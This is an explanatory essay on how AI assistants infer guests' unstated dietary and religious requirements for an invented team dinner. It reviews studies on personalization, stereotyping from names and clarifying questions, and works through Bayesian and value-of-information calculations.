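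These models are also from 2024, and the requirement in the test belonged to the user. In the invented dinner it belongs to Guest C, who isn't part of the conversation, while the user and perhaps several colleagues are keen on steak, which looks harder if anything. A general instruction to be helpful and harmless did little, but an instruction to consider the user's personal risks and constraints helped a good deal. As in TAC, the instruction that worked specified what the model should look for.

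### How much searching is enough

Searching takes time, costs money and may expose private details about the guests, so an assistant shouldn't search seven people's messages for every simple food request. In *AURA*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that the assistant first estimate how much the request leaves out and then set a limit on its searches.

In one example of how the AURA system works, someone asks "Where is Lin Wei?" The literal answer is a place, but the person may want to know whether she is free to talk. Before using any tools, the system writes down the literal need and some possible unstated ones, then scores the gap between them from 0 to 1. A score below 0.2 allows no lookups, and the limit rises in steps to five at 0.8 or above. The Lin Wei question scores 0.6, which allows three lookups, but the system stops after two, when a lookup shows that she is busy.

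Li and colleagues tested this on 100 questions in a simulated town with five inhabitants. A model graded how fully each answer covered the unstated need, from 0 to 1. AURA averaged 0.804. An ordinary agent that chose its lookups as it went averaged 0.733, and a system that answered only the literal question averaged 0.223. Most of the benefit therefore came from looking things up, and estimating the gap in advance added less.

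AURA also suggests which tools to use, but the average rose further, to 0.827, when Li and colleagues removed these suggestions and kept only the limit on lookups. The score helps the system decide whether to search, but it is a crude guide, because questions with higher scores benefited less from the extra effort. Most of the method's advantage also disappeared without the few worked examples in the prompt.

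A team dinner for seven would need a higher limit, because five lookups aren't enough to check each guest even once. The limit should grow with the number of people affected and with how hard the result is to undo. Raising it won't help when the records don't contain the information. Li and colleagues found no improvement on outside tests where the system couldn't reach the hidden facts or already had them.

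AURA's answers covered more of the unstated need than the ordinary agent's, but human raters judged them less accurate, and they were nearly twice as long. Li and colleagues conclude that the lookups supported a smaller share of the claims in AURA's answers, and they suggest that the system state only what a lookup returned. Under that rule, the assistant in the invented dinner could tell the user that Guest B has a calendar block every Friday from sunset, but not that he is an observant Jew, because the calendar doesn't show that.

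### Finding a requirement and planning around it

When an assistant books the wrong restaurant, it may have missed a requirement, or it may have known the requirement and planned badly. These problems need different remedies. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated them in simulated homes, using 290 preferences about things like whether to wash fruit before cutting it, where to store food and which chore to do first. The paper appears in the proceedings of EMNLP 2026, a language processing conference, and includes models as recent as GPT-5.5.

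Xu and colleagues give a model three records of what a person did before, then a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" in a new setting. They count how many actions they would have to add, remove or replace to turn its plan into the correct one. For preferences about where things go and how to handle them, a correct plan has about 16 actions. When GPT-5.5 was given the preference in words, its plans were off by an average of 0.14 actions. When it had to infer the preference from the three records and plan in one go, they were off by 6.07. Asking it to write down the preference before planning cut the error to 2.41.

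For these preferences, nearly all the difficulty was finding out what the person wanted. Planning was a bigger problem when the preference concerned the order of several chores. Even when GPT-5.5 was told the preference, its plans were off by almost 10 actions out of about 36.

Xu and colleagues also took the records away, so GPT-5.5 had to guess from common sense. It named the right preference 50% of the time, down from 85%. Accuracy fell only from 92% to 82% for storage and handling, but from 78% to 19% for the order of chores. Common sense works when most people want the same thing. A dinner based on what most people eat will suit most of the guests, but not the one with an unusual requirement, whom the search was meant to protect.

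The study probably makes the task look easier than it would be for a personal assistant. Xu and colleagues give the model the three relevant records, whereas Guest C's email is among thousands of others, and they note that a real system would have to retrieve the evidence itself. The preferences in the study also belong to the person giving the instruction, and none of them is a religious rule. Still, writing the requirement down first takes little effort and is easy to copy. A line such as "Guest C eats no animal products (her email)" reminds the assistant of the diet while it compares restaurants, and the user can quickly correct the line if it is wrong.

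### Norms that come out in conversation

Some requirements emerge only as the user explains the situation. *CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users from ten countries in East and Southeast Asia. In one dialogue, a Malaysian Chinese father wants help negotiating with a hotel over a tea ceremony before his child's wedding. The scenario includes a list of things to avoid, such as burning incense indoors against the fire rules or holding major wedding rites in the seventh lunar month, but the assistant doesn't know about the list. The father mentions relevant details over several messages but never says outright what to avoid.

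Each of 18 models went through 14,610 dialogues. GPT-5.4 avoided every taboo and safety problem on the list in 91.0% of its dialogues, and the average across models was 81.2%. GPT-5 mini gave the best help overall, scoring 4.28 out of 5.

These rates are far higher than those in *Implicit Intelligence*, but the task is easier because an assistant can avoid a taboo by never suggesting the forbidden thing, while it has to look for a hidden setting to find it. The father also knows his family's customs and keeps supplying hints. In the invented dinner, the user sends one message and may know nothing about Guest B's Fridays, so even a longer conversation might not bring them up.

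The grading is also open to question, because GPT-5 mini, the model that came top for quality, played the users and scored the dialogues. Tan and colleagues checked its scores against those of 42 people from the relevant regions. Its scores were within one point of the human consensus 90.1% of the time, slightly more often than two human raters were within a point of each other. That is reassuring, although the dialogues in this check came from a mode in which the assistant had seen the hidden rules, not from the test itself.

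GPT-5 mini gave slightly worse help to some minorities, including Tamil Hindus and Indian Muslims in Southeast Asia. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was only 0.165 points on the five-point scale. But a dinner assistant especially needs to get these guests' requirements right, because a restaurant chosen for the majority is least likely to suit them.

Tan and colleagues assign taboos to their simulated users partly by region, ethnicity and religion, and they warn against treating these labels as rules about real people. CASA goes further and sets its norms by country. Under those norms, wine is always a bad gift in Iran, although the country's Armenian Christians may legally make and drink it. A model can do well on either test by learning what is typical of a group. In the invented dinner, it would also have to find out whether the guest follows the custom.

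## Inferring a requirement from evidence without stereotyping

In the hypothetical dinner, Guest C's email is the easiest record for the assistant to interpret. It states her diet outright, so the main doubt is whether it is out of date. Guest A's two meatless lunch orders are harder to interpret. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much they should change the assistant's estimate.

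### Guest A's two lunches

Let the hypothesis be that Guest A cannot eat the meat at an ordinary steakhouse, for religious, ethical or medical reasons. The assistant starts with a prior, the probability it gives the hypothesis before counting the evidence. Suppose the prior is 0.10 (an invented figure, like the others in this example), or odds of 1 to 9.

The assistant then compares how likely a meatless order would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false. Suppose the probability is 0.9 if it is true. It isn't 1, because a guest who eats only halal meat might have ordered chicken at a lunch place that served it halal. Suppose the probability is 0.3 if the hypothesis is false, since plenty of people who eat meat also order risotto. The odds form of Bayes' rule is:

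posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the evidence if true ÷ probability of the evidence if false)

Each meatless order multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. The first order raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 0.25. If the second order is independent of the first, it raises them to 9:9, so the posterior (the probability after counting the evidence) is 0.50.

Evidence against the hypothesis counts too. If Guest A had ordered meat at a third lunch, that order would have had a probability of 0.1 under the hypothesis and 0.7 otherwise, so it would have divided the odds by 7 and lowered the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to about 0.13. An assistant that searches only for meatless orders will miss this evidence. A meatless order is almost no evidence at a restaurant where nearly every dish is meatless, because almost anyone would order one there.

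The calculation treats the two orders as independent, but they probably aren't, because someone who likes vegetables at one lunch will still like them at the next. Suppose that 10% of people like Guest A have the requirement, another 20% have no restriction but prefer meatless food, and both groups order a meatless meal 90% of the time. The remaining 70% order one about 13% of the time. People without the requirement still order one 30% of the time on average, so the first lunch is as strong evidence of the requirement as before, but later lunches add much less.

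| Meatless orders in a row | Probability if orders are independent | Probability if some guests have a lasting taste |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

In the last column, the probability never rises above one third, however many lunches the assistant observes. People with the taste are twice as common as people with the requirement, and both order the same way, so the assistant can't distinguish them by their orders. But if Guest A once asked a waiter whether the soup contained chicken stock, that would be strong evidence of a requirement, because people who merely like vegetables rarely ask.

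Because the inputs are guesses, the difference between 0.32 and 0.50 matters little. With either figure, the assistant doesn't know whether Guest A can eat at a steakhouse, and what it should do depends on how much trouble asking would cause and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### The requirement and the reason behind it

The hypothesis that Guest A can't eat the steak would be true if Guest A were a vegetarian, a Muslim who eats only halal meat, or a Jew who eats only kosher meat. Suppose the posterior of 0.50 is made up of 0.30 for vegetarians and vegans, 0.12 for halal, 0.05 for kosher and 0.03 for everything else. No single explanation is then likely, but there is still an even chance that Guest A can't eat the steak, and the booking depends only on that chance. An assistant that picks a religion for Guest A adds a claim that is probably false and gains little from it.

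Knowing the reason for a dietary requirement is somewhat useful, because a vegetable dish from an ordinary kitchen suits most vegetarians but not everyone who keeps kosher. The assistant can account for this by making hypotheses about what the person can eat, such as "can eat a vegetarian dish from an ordinary kitchen", and estimating separately how likely each one is.

Guest B's calendar is much stronger evidence about religion. Suppose one colleague in 100 keeps the Sabbath, and half of that group block out Fridays from sunset. Among the others, suppose only one in 1,000 has a weekly block that moves with the sunset. The block then multiplies the odds that Guest B keeps the Sabbath by 500, which raises the probability from 0.01 to about 0.83. But to make the booking, the assistant only needs to know when Guest B is free, which the calendar already shows.

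If 80% of Sabbath-keeping colleagues needed a kosher restaurant, the probability that Guest B needs one would be about 0.67. That is a good reason to look at kosher options for another evening, but it doesn't justify concluding that Guest B needs a kosher restaurant or recording Guest B as an observant Jew, even setting aside how the law treats an inferred religion.

### The four guests without evidence

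Suppose each of the remaining four guests has a 5% chance of having a strict requirement that the assistant has found no sign of. The chance that none of them has one is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, so the chance that at least one does is about 19%. With twelve such guests, it would be about 46%.

This assumes that the guests' diets are independent. A married couple may well share a diet, which makes it slightly more likely that nobody has a requirement. Even so, the assistant can be fairly confident about each guest and still have a one-in-five chance of booking a place where somebody can't eat.

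### What a name or nationality reveals

The assistant also has these four guests' names, but a name is weak evidence of religion or country of origin, and either of those is weak evidence of diet.

A person's religion is a poor guide to what they eat. In Pew Research Center surveys, 17% of Jewish Americans said they kept kosher at home (2020), and 44% of Hindus in India called themselves vegetarian (2019–2020). Figures for halal are harder to use, because people who say they eat halal may mean that they avoid pork or that they eat only certified meat.

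These percentages describe people who told an interviewer their religion, and guessing religion from a name adds more uncertainty. If, hypothetically, half the Americans with a certain surname were Jewish, the chance that one of them kept a kosher home would be around 9%. Keeping kosher is also far more common among Orthodox Jews than among other Jews, and a surname doesn't show which community someone belongs to, if any.

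An assistant could just as easily make the opposite mistake by assuming that no Jewish American keeps kosher at home. It would be right 83% of the time, but wrong about everyone who does keep kosher, and they are the people for whom the question matters.

### How models respond to names

Names change language models' answers. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) put each of 900 common first names from 30 countries in a prompt as the user's own name, then asked open questions about food and drink, clothing, and traditions. A second model judged whether each answer leaned towards one culture, and its judgements matched those of human annotators 91% of the time. Because models favour some cultures even without a name, the study subtracted that baseline.

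Japanese, Korean and Indian names were among those with the strongest effects, with increases of 20 to 35 percentage points in some categories. Most names had much less effect. Names that several countries share produced culturally slanted answers 4% of the time, compared with 7% for other names. For users called Ali, the models leaned towards Turkish suggestions most often, then Iranian, Moroccan and Egyptian ones, each no more than 8% of the time.

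The models also tended to choose the dominant country when a name was ambiguous. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the model listed Canada as a possible origin but chose another country, often the United States, when it could give only one answer. The figure was 55% for Brazilian names and 22.5% for Indian names.

These tests concern cuisine rather than dietary rules. Suggesting sushi to someone called Takashi assumes they like it, and Takashi may be a vegan. Like CASA, the test treats each country as one culture, so it can't distinguish between Hindus, Muslims and Jains from the same Indian city.

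A model's response to a name may not reflect a consistent idea of the group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for health, salary and legal advice to three models, including GPT-5.2. They signalled that the user was Black or White through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and also tested African American dialect against standard English. They measured how much each signal changed the answer compared with the same question asked without it.

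Different signals for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that correlated at only about 0.66. The correlation should have been higher if the models had a stable picture of each group. The same kind of signal changed the answers for Black and White users almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, so the kind of signal mattered more than the group it was supposed to indicate. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured.

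When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users in 9% to 36% of cases from their names, depending on the list of names, and in 99% of cases when users stated their race explicitly. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet when dialect was the signal, its answers differed more by race than those of either other model. It seems to have responded directly to the wording. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six signals across seven models and found that the signals were highly correlated overall, but that the choice of signal could change a conclusion about bias.

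These two studies make it harder to defend a model's use of names as ordinary statistical reasoning. The model may be responding to something other than a survey figure, such as the share of Hindus who are vegetarian, and it may respond differently if the same fact about a guest comes from an email signature instead of a contact list. Neither study is about meals, however, and Tonneau and colleagues restricted the models to one-word or one-number answers.

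### Food as a clue to identity

Models also make the reverse inference, from what people eat to who they are. An assistant that reads two lunch orders might infer Guest A's background without being asked.

An early study by Kantharuban and colleagues, *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), found that chatbots adjusted their recommendations to a user's assumed race and didn't disclose this when asked. For *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández built 14,000 scripted conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some conversations used neutral items such as bread, and others used items that research associates with a particular group, such as miso soup. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect which group the model had assigned to the user.

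After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classed the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with the model Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. But when the user asked directly about their own race or another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. The assumption showed up more readily in other tasks. For example, when asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

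Stating the facts at the start helped, but it didn't always prevent the error. When users gave their gender and then discussed topics associated with another one, Llama assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time, according to the probe. Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct this by adjusting the model's internal state towards the identity the user had given. The same technique failed when the user hadn't given an identity. Pushing the model towards "no information" made some answers mention the stereotyped group more often.

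All three models were small and are now old, and the researchers chose topics for their strong associations, so these rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The method can still be used to check an assistant, by running the booking again with Guest A's name changed, or with the lunch orders left out, and seeing whether the choice of restaurant changes. This is a better check than asking the assistant "Did you assume Guest A is Hindu?", because its answer may not reflect what influenced the choice.

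### What happens when the assistant has a profile

Developers often personalise a model by giving it a short profile of the person. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a model understand the individual or only the group. They asked seven models to predict how each of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, had answered 55 questions. The models had either no information about the person, a profile listing details such as age, education and continent, or a simulated conversation based on that profile.

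Profiles improved the predictions of five of the seven models. GPT-5.1's predictions had an average correlation of 0.584 with people's real answers when it had no information about them, and 0.613 when it had a profile. But its predictions also moved towards the typical answers of each person's demographic group, and for 80.8% of people they were closer to those answers than the person's own answers were. Zhong and colleagues estimated the natural rate at 50% by comparing people with others from the same group.

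A high score on this measure shows that the model isn't picking up what is distinctive about the person, but it doesn't prove that the model has reasoned badly. A forecaster who knew only a person's age and education, and who always guessed the typical answer for that group, would score close to 100%. That might be the best guess available, because staying near the average is good statistical reasoning when the evidence is thin. With the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, however, profiles pulled predictions towards the group and also made them less accurate.

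When a conversation replaced the profile, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 32.4%. Zhong and colleagues take this as a reason to build up a history of individual interactions instead of using demographic labels. But given conversations about careers and investments, GPT-5.1's accuracy correlations were 0.539 and 0.574, both lower than when it had no information about the person. Its answers had moved away from the group without getting closer to the individual. This is unsurprising, since a chat about changing jobs contains little about someone's religious values. Similarly, a hundred emails about budgets won't reveal what Guest D eats, so the assistant needs evidence about the requirement itself.

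### Learning a rule from what people did

Unlike a demographic guess, an inference from past choices is based on the individual's own behavior, but the assistant has to work out which feature of those choices mattered. Suppose both of Guest A's meatless lunches were at Italian restaurants. The assistant could conclude that Guest A avoids meat, or that Guest A likes Italian food. It will learn which is right only when the two explanations would lead to different choices, for instance between an Italian grill and a Thai restaurant with good tofu.

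*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this problem. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by a user who always prefers options that combine a certain value with a certain surface feature, for example pairing harm avoidance with formal language. In the test question, one option has only the value and the other has only the surface feature, and the model must predict which one the user would choose.

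The nine models followed the value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Forty examples worked no better than five. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because their reasoning focused on the surface features. Explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%. The models did best when the value was tradition, which is mildly encouraging for religious rules, but their rate of 51% was still about the same as guessing.

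Some of these predictions may be reasonable, because the examples fit both explanations perfectly and some people do choose by style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that differences between models are more informative than the raw rates. They told the people in their human checks which value the user held, so those checks don't show how well a person would infer it. The result is still a reason to be careful with dining histories. On their own, these models would probably have learned "likes Italian" from Guest A's lunches, and they were much better at matching options to values when the researchers named the value.

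A requirement may also apply only in some situations. If both of Guest A's lunches were on Fridays in March, Guest A might be a Catholic keeping Lent, who would have no such restriction at a dinner in June. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inference with 756 simulated histories. The model reads eight earlier conversations and must infer what the user wants in a new one. In one history, a researcher wants classical methods when writing with Dr Chen, who distrusts newer ones, and computational methods when writing with Dr Park. In a third of the histories, the user holds an opposite preference in another context, and in another third, the user has changed their mind.

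Less than half of what each of the ten models inferred matched the real preference (precision below 50%), and each model missed more than a third of what the preference contained (recall below 65%). The models date from early 2025 or before. Kim and colleagues tested detailed requirements for written work and left out simple lifestyle preferences, such as not eating spicy food. A dietary rule should therefore be easier to state once the assistant has found it, but deciding when it applies may be just as hard.

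Groups also have habits, and only some of them are norms. Suppose the team in the dinner example has always gone to the same pub, sat upstairs and avoided the pork sharing platter. The choice of pub and table may be accidental, but avoiding the platter may matter a great deal to two of the guests. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer model joins a group of models that discuss exam questions. The others follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with an invented word, and withhold their reasoning from any model that breaks it.

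The newcomer couldn't learn the rule from a record of the last ten discussions, even with a leading model. It did better with a separate component meant to identify the norm and edit the newcomer's messages to fit it, though the results varied a lot with the type of rule and the model. When the other members also had meaningless habits, the newcomer copied those too. In one case the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the component wrote down a rule that also included three irrelevant markers. The models that followed the norm best also copied irrelevant habits the most, and penalising this copying didn't stop it.

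Wynn and colleagues found some evidence that attention to refusals reduced the copying. Paying attention to refusals would also help the dinner assistant. It would learn far more about what the team requires from one evening when somebody ordered the pork platter and two people ate nothing than from a hundred evenings at the pub.

### Should an assistant use group statistics?

One reason to use knowledge about groups is that every assistant starts from some default assumptions. If it ignores what it knows about groups, it will in practice treat everyone as a typical member of the majority, and may pick a wine bar for a Muslim guest because most people like wine bars. Models already have such defaults. Pawar and colleagues found that, without a name, models' suggestions leaned towards countries such as the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy. Thoughtful human hosts also use background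 knowledge, and someone who checks for halal dishes before inviting a new colleague from Karachi is usually being kind.

But it can be wrong to presume that someone holds a belief, even when the guess is reasonable. Guest D may have made sacrifices to leave her parents' religion, and may not want to explain that to a waiter who brings her the halal menu. Pawar and colleagues argue that repeated presumptions of this kind can invalidate the identity of people with mixed or migrant backgrounds. Neplenbroek and colleagues accept that adapting to users can help them, but think that it shouldn't rest on stereotypes alone and that people should know about the inference and control its use.

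An assistant can also mistake the results of its own presumption for evidence. If it books halal restaurants for Guest D because of her name, her record will soon show a series of halal restaurants. If it then counts these visits as new evidence, it will become more and more confident in its own assumption. It should ignore its own earlier choices when inferring her requirements, unless she confirmed them.

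Both sides have a point, but they conflict less often than it seems, because statistics can inform the choice of restaurant without assuming what any particular guest believes. A caterer feeding 300 conference delegates has to estimate how many vegetarian and halal meals to order, and the delegates then choose for themselves. Likewise, the 19% figure for the four guests gives the assistant a reason to prefer a flexible menu or find out more, without singling anyone out.

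Adding names to that calculation changes little. Suppose Guest D's name raised her chance of a strict requirement from 5% to 15%, which is generous given the survey figures. The chance that at least one of the four guests has such a requirement would rise from 19% to 27%. An assistant that would look for a flexible menu at 27% should also look for one at 19%. Using the name would also mean treating one guest differently because of it.

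Names have more influence when there are few options. If the only two restaurants with a free table were a halal grill and a vegetarian café, the choice would depend on which requirement was more likely, and group statistics would help estimate that. But a wrong guess in such a case leaves someone without a meal, so the assistant would do better to find out what all seven guests can eat.

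## Deciding whether to ask, assume or choose a safe option

In the invented example, Guest A ordered two meatless lunches. The chance that Guest A can't eat at a steakhouse is 50% if the two orders count as independent evidence and 32% if they don't. The assistant can assume Guest A eats meat and book the steakhouse, book a restaurant that suits Guest A either way, or ask the user first.

Each question interrupts a user who delegated the task to avoid interruptions. The assistant should ask when it expects that knowing the answer before acting will improve the result enough to justify the interruption. This expected improvement is called the value of information.

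### The calculation for Guest A

Let p be the probability that Guest A can't eat the steakhouse's meat, and leave the other six guests aside. Suppose the steakhouse is worth 10 points if Guest A can eat there and −40 if not. A restaurant that suits Guest A either way is worth 7, because the rest of the team would like it a little less. A question to the user costs 1 point, and for now the user always knows the answer. The expected values are:

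- Book the steakhouse: 10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p
- Book the safe restaurant: 7
- Ask first: 10(1 − p) + 7p − 1 = 9 − 3p

If the assistant asks whether Guest A can eat at the steakhouse, it books the steakhouse if the answer is yes and the safe restaurant if it is no. Asking is an inconvenience in both cases.

At p = 0.50, the steakhouse is worth −15, the safe restaurant 7 and asking 7.5. Asking is the best choice whenever p is between about 2% and 67%. Below that range, the risk is too small to justify bothering the user, and above it, the assistant would probably choose the safe restaurant after asking anyway. Asking is also best at the lower estimate of 32%, where it is worth about 8, so the assistant doesn't need to decide which of its two estimates is right.

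Asking can help more when the assistant is less uncertain. Before subtracting the points lost by asking, the answer adds an average of 2.8 points at p = 0.06 but only 1.5 at p = 0.50. In both cases, the assistant can get 7 points without asking by booking the safe restaurant, so the answer helps only if Guest A can eat steak, which adds 3 points. The chance that Guest A can eat steak is 94% at p = 0.06 and 50% at p = 0.50.

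### What moves the thresholds

The range in which asking is best depends on the other figures, all of them invented.

| Change to the example | Asking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| None | 2% and 67% |
| A question costs 2 | 4% and 33% |
| A question costs 3 | Never |
| The safe restaurant is worth 8 | 2% and 50% |
| The safe restaurant is worth 9 | Never |
| A steakhouse that Guest A can't eat at is worth −400 | 0.2% and 67% |
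| The assistant can cancel, and always learns of a mistake in time | 50% and 67% |

If a question carries a 2-point penalty, perhaps because the user is in a meeting, the assistant should book the safe restaurant for Guest A at p = 0.50 without asking. A better safe restaurant also makes asking less worthwhile, so looking for a place that everyone would enjoy can save the user a question.

The last row covers the case where the assistant books the steakhouse, hears about the problem before the deadline and loses 2 points by switching to the safe restaurant. A mistake then scores 5 points instead of −40, and booking first is better than asking as long as p is below 50%.

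No gain elsewhere can outweigh a hard constraint, so once the assistant knows that Guest A eats only halal meat, it should rule out the steakhouse without weighing anything. While it is unsure, it should use a finite loss, here 40 points. Almost every restaurant has some small chance of breaking some guest's rule, so an infinite loss would make them all equally unacceptable. The exact size of the loss matters less than one might expect. A loss ten times larger moves the lower threshold from 2% to 0.2%, but the upper one stays at 67% because neither asking nor the safe restaurant risks the loss.

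That assumes the vegetarian café is safe, but the 50% estimate for Guest A included a 5% chance of a kosher diet, which the café might not meet. If that mistake also scores −40, the café's expected value falls from 7 to 4.65, and asking becomes much more attractive, provided a suitable kosher restaurant exists.

### How an assistant can estimate these values

A real assistant has no table of payoffs and has to come up with the possibilities itself. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an assistance game, a formal model in which a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows at the start. In the paper's version, the user opens with a request, and then the two take turns. The assistant can ask a question or act, and the user can answer, correct the assistant or end the conversation.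 Both receive the same score, which is how well the result fits the user's hidden intent, minus a penalty for making the user read questions, write answers and put up with wrong actions.

The REVOIR method looks one step ahead because finding the perfect strategy would mean planning through every conversation that could follow, which isn't feasible. It works with existing language models and needs no extra training.

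REVOIR first has a language model write several hypotheses about what the user wants (five in the tests on ambiguous questions). The model scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR scales the scores to add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. In the invented dinner example, the hypotheses might be that the user wants a place for a vegetarian colleague, a place with halal meat, or just a good steak.

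To estimate the value of asking, the model drafts candidate questions and predicts how the user would reply to each one if each hypothesis were true. For each predicted reply, REVOIR updates the weights, drafts the action it would then take and scores that action against the hypotheses. The value of asking is the average score minus a penalty for the question and the reply. If every predicted reply leads to the same restaurant, asking doesn't improve the choice.

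To estimate the value of acting, REVOIR drafts an action straight away and scores it against the same hypotheses. If the user can correct mistakes, it adds the expected gain from a second attempt, minus a penalty for the correction. It asks only when asking has a higher value than acting, and it repeats the comparison after each reply.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" to mean the whole expected score after an answer, not just the improvement, but this doesn't change the result of the comparison. They prove that, leaving aside any drawback of asking, an answer can't lower the expected score of an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of options. Such an assistant has reason not to ask only if asking has a drawback or the answer wouldn't change what it does.

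### Results on household planning

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a simulation in which an assistant prepares meals in a household with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the final result satisfies.

REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users whose profiles appeared as examples in its prompt, and 56% for users whose profiles it didn't have. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions in this simulation satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a model that always asked.

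The examples account for part of the advantage. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as the model that always asked, but asked one eleventh as many questions. Questions carried almost no penalty in this test, so REVOIR seems to have asked few mainly because it estimated that the answers would help little. The 56% and 59% also come from the best of several ways of updating its hypotheses. On the other hand, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before planning, while the other methods could ask along the way.

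For a team dinner, 59% would be a poor result because about four in ten preferences would go unmet. The score also gives non-dairy milk the same weight as the order in which the drinks arrive. Non-dairy milk could be a hard constraint for a vegan or someone with an allergy, so an assistant for group meals would need a score that counts violations of hard constraints separately.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

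A capable model may not weigh all this well without a special method. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous factual questions, where the right answer depends on what the user meant. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, as an ordinary agent that reasons in text and then decides whether to ask or answer. Above the low setting, it asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other reasoning models followed a similar pattern.

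The extra reasoning apparently went into improving the answer rather than considering whether a question would help. An assistant that did the same would argue well for the steakhouse but still rely on an unchecked guess about Guest A. However, the evidence comes from small models and factual questions, and the household test didn't vary reasoning effort.

The same experiment included a version of REVOIR that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods of this kind gave answers about as good as REVOIR's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. For example, learning the reason for Guest A's diet would remove a lot of uncertainty without necessarily changing the booking.

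REVOIR was also the only method that relied on corrections when they were available. In tests with a small Llama model where the simulated user could reject a wrong answer, it needed two to four questions and corrections per conversation, while a method that kept asking until it was confident needed up to twelve. A language model played all the users, and human annotators agreed with it about whether a user would accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. Real users may be less patient or less clear about what they want.

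### When the user has little attention to spare

The dinner calculation gives every question the same 1-point penalty, but the real burden depends on how busy the user is and what else they have delegated. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models one person who supervises several agents, each missing a piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, continue with work that doesn't need the missing information, or wait, and it may also have a question pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

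A failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, because the records may not contain the answer. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success, but after three failures the next search has only about an 8% chance. How long the agent should search before asking depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. With the other penalties in that example, the agent should ask at once if the interruption penalty is 1.5 or less, and only after three failed searches if it is 8.

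An agent with other useful work should sometimes ask earlier than an idle one. Searching for the answer takes time away from that work, but the agent can keep working while it waits for a reply. In the invented dinner, the assistant still has to find out which restaurants have a table for eight on Friday. It could send its question about Guest A immediately, check tables in the meantime, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer in an email.

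The number of questions an assistant asks is a poor measure of how well it uses someone's attention. In one calculation by Wang and colleagues, letting an agent withdraw its question reduced the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, even though the chance that the person answered rose from 50% to 75%.

When several agents are working, a question from one also delays the others. Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other, and compared it with simpler rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Its average penalty was 18% lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. But it was only 1.1% lower than that of a policy that weighed searching against asking for each task separately and ignored the delays. The difference grew to 12%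 with 48 tasks. Someone who has delegated a dinner, a trip and a birthday present would therefore get nearly all the benefit from weighing searching against asking for each task separately.

They repeated the comparison with language-model agents that had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the policy cost the same as always asking. When the person was rarely available, it saved between 11% and 27% compared with always asking, though each figure is an average over only ten sets of tasks.

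Agents in this model can't act on a guess, and every answer they receive is correct. Wang and colleagues mention both limitations. They are serious for the dinner because the model leaves out the safe restaurant, which is often the best choice when the user is hard to reach. An assistant could reserve the safe restaurant with free cancellation and then ask the user, so the team still has somewhere to eat if the user doesn't reply by Friday.

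### OpenAI's rule on clarifying questions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* comes close to that combination. When a user's intent is unclear, the assistant should give a robust answer or make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. When carrying out tasks, it should be more cautious and minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

OpenAI's original rule for models was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to its *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025 the rule had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The later version is only a guideline, so an assistant can skip the questions if the user doesn't seem to want them.

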